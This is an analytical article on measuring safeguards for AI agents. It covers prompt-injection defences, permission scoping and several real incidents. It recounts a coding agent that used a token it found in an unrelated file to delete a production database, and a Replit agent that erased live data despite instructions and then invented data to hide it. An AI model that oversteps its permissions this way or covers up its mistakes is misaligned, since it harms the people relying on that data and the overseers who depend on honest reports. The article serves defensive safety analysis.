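Ajar's attack figures are probably the most useful of these, because they don't depend on whether the agent obeys the attacker. Its harm-weighted scores can't serve as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because they vary with the weights chosen and don't reflect how often an agent would make each call. Progent, for example, scores 10.3% with the standard weights but 17.0% if every unneeded call counts equally.

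Even the better estimates apply only to attacks like those in the benchmark. Unlike a pressure surge acting on a relief valve, an attacker can look for weak points. One who learned that Progent would allow any rent amount could exploit that gap every time. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to defeat Progent and found only a marginal increase in attack success. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a better attack.

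Benchmarks also become outdated. Sharma, Lin and colleagues tried AgentDojo's standard attack on a newer agent with no defence, and it failed. Any defence tested this way would have appeared perfect, even if it did nothing.

For attacks of this kind, a PFD of 0.1 for Progent would be a cautious rounding of the results and is within HSE's tenfold cap. Auto mode's result is slightly too high to support even a PFD of 0.1. None of these figures is a PFD for the staging agent's own mistakes, because the experiments didn't measure how often a defence blocks the mistakes an agent actually makes.

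### When the policy repeats the agent's mistake

Prompt injection is a favourable test for a policy written by a model. Progent's model writes the first rules before the agent reads the attacker's text, so the text can't affect them. An ambiguous request from the user could mislead both the agent and the model that writes the policy, because both read it.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to "rebuild the old database", meaning the staging copy, and the agent misreads this as production. If the policy-writing model makes the same mistake half the time, the policy's PFD for this cause is 0.5, even if it stops 97.5% of attacks. The 0.5 is invented, but the risk is plausible in Shi and colleagues' main experiments, where GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Using a different model to write the policies might help, but they didn't test whether it would make different mistakes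 from the agent.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that an error in PAuth's translation is very unlikely to permit a harmful call, because the mistaken rule would have to match the call's exact arguments by coincidence. That is reasonable for random errors, but the agent and the service's model could both make the same mistake. If both take "the old database" to mean the production database, the rule will match the harmful call.

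A rule written by a person is easier to credit than one written by a model. Progent lets a company add permanent rules that take priority over the model's, such as one that forbids deletion in production. On ASB, manual rules reduced attack success to zero. The company would still have to check that every route to production goes through Progent. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Progent's default refusal message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments, which could lead the agent to use one of the unchecked tools.

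### The pressure to widen permissions again

Refusing a small share of legitimate calls can stop a large share of tasks. If a task needs ten calls and the defence has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing each one, independently of the others, all ten get through only 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. This helps to explain why the agent completed only 50.5% of tasks with AC4A, even though AC4A allowed 71.5% of the necessary calls in a typical task.

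Changing the policy during a task can also cause inconsistent refusals. In 16 cases, Progent allowed a call at one point in a task and refused it at another, although the task permitted it at both. A user who sees such a refusal may reasonably conclude that the policy is broken and give the agent more access.

Narrow permissions can also mean that users must answer many confirmation prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. A simulated cautious user still saw only a quarter as many prompts as they would have if every operation required separate permission. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates, but this figure isn't comparable with MiniScope's rates, which are shares of user requests.

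MiniScope lets users avoid further prompts by choosing "Always allow", which grants the scope in all future sessions. A user who always chose this option saw prompts only for the first few requests. But the agent then had every scope it had ever needed, and an attacker could misuse any of them during an unrelated task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over a permission's lifetime.

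Administrators face similar pressure. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that policies take work to write, that errors in them can break a system's functions, and that narrow scopes can complicate workflows. Broad access causes less visible trouble, since a surplus permission may do no harm for years while a missing one produces an error the same day. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it.

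Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues for preventing misuse by withholding credentials the agent doesn't need. This works only while the agent can't get those credentials. If users and administrators gradually restore access, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) measured with the original permissions no longer applies. The company would need to measure it again with the permissions the agent has after months of approvals.

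## Incidents and surveys from deployed agents

Accidents at real companies involve things that benchmarks usually leave out, such as forgotten tokens and badly placed backups. One well-documented accident, at PocketOS, closely resembles the staging-database example. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses.

### The PocketOS deletion

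On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment. Crane, who founded PocketOS, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X the next day.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (the cloud equivalent of a disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

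The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so PocketOS lost those too. The newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

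Railway restored the missing data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team had restored it within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. In Railway's response to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. Accounts based only on Crane's first post therefore overstate the permanent loss.

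Some retellings also misidentify the token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key rather than a Railway token. AWS policies can restrict a key to named actions, so an analyst relying on this account could conclude that PocketOS ignored an available control, when Railway's tokens may not have offered it.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the tokens' access could be limited. Crane says that every Railway token had full authority, with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS used an account token, the broadest type, and could have chosen one limited to a single workspace, project or environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access.

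A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes these token types by the resources they cover and mentions more detailed permissions only for applications that connect through OAuth. If PocketOS needed to manage the web domains of its production services, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

### Which safeguards could have worked

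Cursor's staging credential played no part in the deletion. Even if PocketOS had restricted that credential to a single staging table, the agent could still have deleted production with the other token, which is like the stray key in the worked example. Limiting the assigned credential therefore earns no credit against this cause.

A problem with the staging credential may have prompted the agent to look for another one. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If agents often respond to refusals this way, narrowing one credential could leave more for every other safeguard to block. The PocketOS incident is only weak evidence for this, because Crane doesn't say whether the credential mismatch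 came from a deliberate limit or a configuration error.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The agent's explanation is plausible, but the token, the command and the result are enough on their own to show which safeguards could have worked.

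| Safeguard | What happened | Credit against this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | The agent sent the command anyway | None as a layer, though they may make such commands rarer |
| Limits on the staging credential | The agent used a different token | None |
| Scope of the Railway token | It permitted the deletion | None |
| Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions | It covered the dashboard but not this command | None |
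| Backups in the volume | PocketOS lost access to them along with the data | None |
| Three-month-old backup | PocketOS restored it | A smaller loss |
| Railway's offsite backups | Railway restored the rest on Sunday | A layer against permanent loss, but not against the outage |

The written rules may have prevented other destructive commands, so one failure doesn't show how well they usually work. (Crane counts Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules as two safeguards, but the same model reads both, so an analyst should count them as one.) The next four safeguards in the table could never have stopped this command. An analyst who had given each of those four a PFD of 0.1 would have claimed a 10,000-fold reduction in risk when they provided none.

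Crane exaggerates in saying that backups in the same volume protect against no failure that matters, since they could still help if somebody deleted a table by mistake and left the volume intact. Railway also says the command only made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard, though that made little practical difference to a customer trying to recover the data on Saturday.

The offsite backups deserve less credit than the outcome suggests. They prevented the permanent loss of three months of data, but the rental companies still had to work through Saturday without it. Permanent loss and a weekend's outage are separate accidents with separate targets. PocketOS couldn't restore the offsite copy on its own, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible. Before the accident, an analyst would have had little evidence that this layer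 would act in time.

A Railway customer had made a similar mistake eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer describes deleting a production volume by mistake. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, with no grace period. The lack of a grace period therefore left data exposed to mistakes by people as well as agents, and a LOPA that covered only agents would have missed some of the cases where one was needed.

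According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers can now undo a volume deletion made through the API within 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting backups, and a reply to the forum question *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* mentions work to separate backups from volumes.

The 48-hour delay makes the command itself less dangerous for everybody, whichever token the agent finds, so it resembles Kletz's strategy of moderation more closely than a narrower token would. But Railway could remove the delay with a software update, and the delay helps only if someone at the customer notices the loss within two days.

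Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server and says that an agent using it cannot go rogue. The server gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but that claim is too strong because the server restricts only what an agent does through it. If PocketOS had connected Cursor to the server and left the old token in the file, the agent could still have sent the same command directly.

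### Three similar accidents

Replit's online coding agent caused a comparable accident in July 2025. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident database, reports that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using the agent when it erased a live production database, despite explicit instructions not to change the code. The agent then invented data to hide the mistake. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution.

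The deletion succeeded, so the agent must have had permission to change the live database. An agent may well need that permission while it is building an application, but the permission is surplus while the agent is supposed to leave the application alone. Lemkin's instructions apparently ruled out changes that the agent's permissions still allowed.

The third accident is disputed. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the Financial Times account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to that account, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

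Amazon blamed user error and denied that AI was the cause. It said the disruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, a spokesperson said that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users change that setting.

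The two accounts are compatible, because harm requires both a destructive command and a role broad enough to allow it. LOPA multiplies the two factors, so its estimate is the same whichever one Amazon calls the cause. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have made the same mistake with the same role. But an agent might choose to delete an environment much more or less often than an engineer would, and the calculation should include that frequency.

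The role may also have defeated a second safeguard. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that the engineer had broader permissions. If those permissions let Kiro skip the approval, a single mistake removed both the limit on the role and the human check. Multiplying the two safeguards' PFDs would then be wrong because they were not independent, just as two controls that read the same policy file are not.

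Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The review would be an independent protection layer only if an overly broad role couldn't be used to bypass it too.

A more recent case matches the staging example almost exactly. In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published in July, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. The backups saved only part of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the consequences of unlimited permissions.

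| Accident | What the broad permission was | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Enabling condition | The token worked as Railway had designed it, and did no harm until the agent used it |
| Replit | Probably an enabling condition | The agent could delete live data although its instructions ruled out changes |
| AWS | Failed layer | Amazon says the role was misconfigured, which implies that it should have been narrower |
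| Claude Opus 5 | Probably an enabling condition | If the agent's permissions were unlimited, there was no limit that could fail |

In all four cases, the initiating event was the agent's decision to delete something. How a company classifies the permission affects what it should measure. If the permission is a failed layer, like Amazon's role, the company should measure how often roles become too broad and how long they stay that way. If it is an enabling condition, like PocketOS's token, the company should measure the share of time that the agent can reach such a token. That share was 100% after PocketOS saved the token in that file, so the condition did not reduce the estimated risk.

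These entries, like those for the staging agent, depend on how the initiating event is worded. If PocketOS defined the event as "Railway accepts a command to delete production", the token's authority would not need a separate entry.

### A collection of 188 cases

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases support treating an agent's own mistakes as a separate scenario from prompt injection. But Cyera sells data-security software, including products for controlling agents, so it benefits from making the problem look large.

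Calculating a damage rate from the 188 cases requires knowing how many agent runs they came from. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if there were a million runs, but about 1 in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Estimating how often agents delete databases would also require knowing how many of the cases involved a deleted database.

Which accidents become known also depends on who talks about them. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within five days, while the public learned of the Amazon outage after employees spoke to a newspaper. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Mistakes in retelling could also add cases. Someone who read both Crane and Smith might count the same accident twice, once for the Railway token and once for the supposed AWS key.

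### What the surveys measured

Surveys can include companies that never publicise their accidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

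Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. CSA's own analysts interpreted the results. The press release describes respondents from organisations of various sizes and locations, but doesn't claim they were a random sample. People who already worried about agents may have been more likely to answer.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a combined 53% of respondents said violations happen "occasionally or sometimes", 8% said they never happen, and the remaining 39% gave some other answer. Zenity's chief executive said in the press release that violations were routine at nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

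Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation broadly, as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access. Its example is a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one of them to request a quote. If the agent's credential allowed it to send email, the access check worked correctly, but the email still counts as a violation. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how often credentials fail, or even the share of organisations where one failed.

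The 47% is closer to a frequency because it covers one year, but it counts organisations rather than incidents. Suppose incidents occurred at random and every organisation had the same average rate, r. The chance of at least one incident in a year would be:

**1 − e^(−r) = 0.47, so r = 0.63 incidents a year**

Some organisations will have had many incidents and still count only once, so the average is probably higher. The rate per agent also depends on how many agents each organisation ran. With 20 agents, the same figure gives about 0.03 incidents a year per agent, and with 1,000 it gives about 0.0006. The 47% also does not separate incidents by severity, so a misdirected email counts the same as a lost database.

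Another Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey gave a different result. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents had agent-related incidents in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* adds that Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 respondents in January 2026. Among organisations with incidents, 61% had data exposed and 43% had operations disrupted.

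With random samples of these sizes, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. The number of incidents may have grown, but the two surveys took place only a few months apart and asked about largely overlapping years. Differences in the questions or respondents seem at least as likely to explain the gap, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the survey.

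Respondents may also have trouble identifying incidents. In a third survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% said they couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. These organisations may blame an agent for an employee's mistake, or miss an agent's mistake because the agent used an employee's login.

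### Permissions that companies grant

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security. Only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access for their specific tasks. Another 38.1% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, and nearly 11% gave them all the permissions of the person who deployed them.

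Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Even if all the doubters were among the 67.3% without task-specific access, at least 61% of respondents were confident despite giving agents broad or inconsistent access. An analyst should therefore check an agent's credential directly rather than rely on a manager's description of it. Cequence sells security products and benefits from this finding, but respondents who wanted to look good had more reason to overreport task-specific access, which 32.7% claimed, than to underreport it.

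In the same survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Of all organisations surveyed, 29% suffered measurable harm, which is about 45% of those that saw an agent act out of scope, and another 36% caught a near miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* gives the near misses as 35.6% of all respondents, and the two groups add up to the full 65%. SecureWorld instead reports the 29% and 36% as shares "of those" that saw an agent act out of scope, which would mean that only 19% of all organisations suffered harm.

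The survey would be more useful for a LOPA if it compared organisations that used least privilege with those that didn't. SecureWorld's account doesn't include that comparison, and a simple one could mislead. Organisations that manage permissions carefully may also notice more incidents, and some may have narrowed their permissions only after an incident. About a third of the organisations say they already had narrow credentials, so an analyst shouldn't treat the 65% as the incident rate without them and then give them full credit for reducing risk.

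Direct measurements would avoid some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions of ChatGPT and Claude connectors with what the software was built to do. A study of deployed agents would also need to record which permissions they used over several months. It couldn't label every unused permission as surplus, because an agent might need permission to restore a backup only once in two years. An agent might also use a permission that its task didn't require, as in the case of PocketOS's token.

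Detection speed affects which safeguards deserve credit. In the first CSA survey, 58% of organisations needed five hours or more to detect and respond to an agent incident. That is far too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, but could be fast enough to reverse one within Railway's 48-hour window. For these organisations, a delay before permanent deletion is more useful than an alarm that reports the command.

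Abandoned projects may also leave stray credentials behind. The survey for Cequence found that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. SecureWorld says most of these were real deployments whose credentials nobody cleaned up, but it gives no figure to support this. If it is right, searching for old tokens when a project ends would reduce the chance of another accident like PocketOS's without changing the remaining agents.

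### Missing runs and prevented accidents

Incident reports can't show how much narrow credentials help, because an agent that deletes production data must have had permission to delete it or a way around the permission check. Broad permission will appear in nearly every report even if it is also common among agents that never cause an accident.

Suppose that 90% of agents that deleted production data were using broad credentials issued for their work. If 90% of all agents have such credentials, those agents delete production data at the same rate as the rest. If only half have them, the deletion rate is nine times as high among agents with broad credentials. The incident reports would look the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know how many agents of each kind were running and how much work they did.

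When a narrow credential prevents an accident, the only result is usually an error message. Companies could count these refusals, but not every refusal prevents an accident. The command might have been harmless, or the agent might have been about to stop, or it might find another way to do the same damage. If PocketOS's staging system had logged the credential mismatch as a blocked action, the company would have counted it as a prevented accident just before losing its database.

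Railway's new deletion delay could provide better data. Each time a customer reverses a deletion, Railway learns of a mistake that would otherwise have destroyed data, and it can compare the number of reversals with the total number of deletion commands. If it also recorded which token was used for each command and whether an agent or a person sent it, it could compare error rates for broad and narrow tokens. The data would still not include commands that agents never sent because they had no token to send them with.
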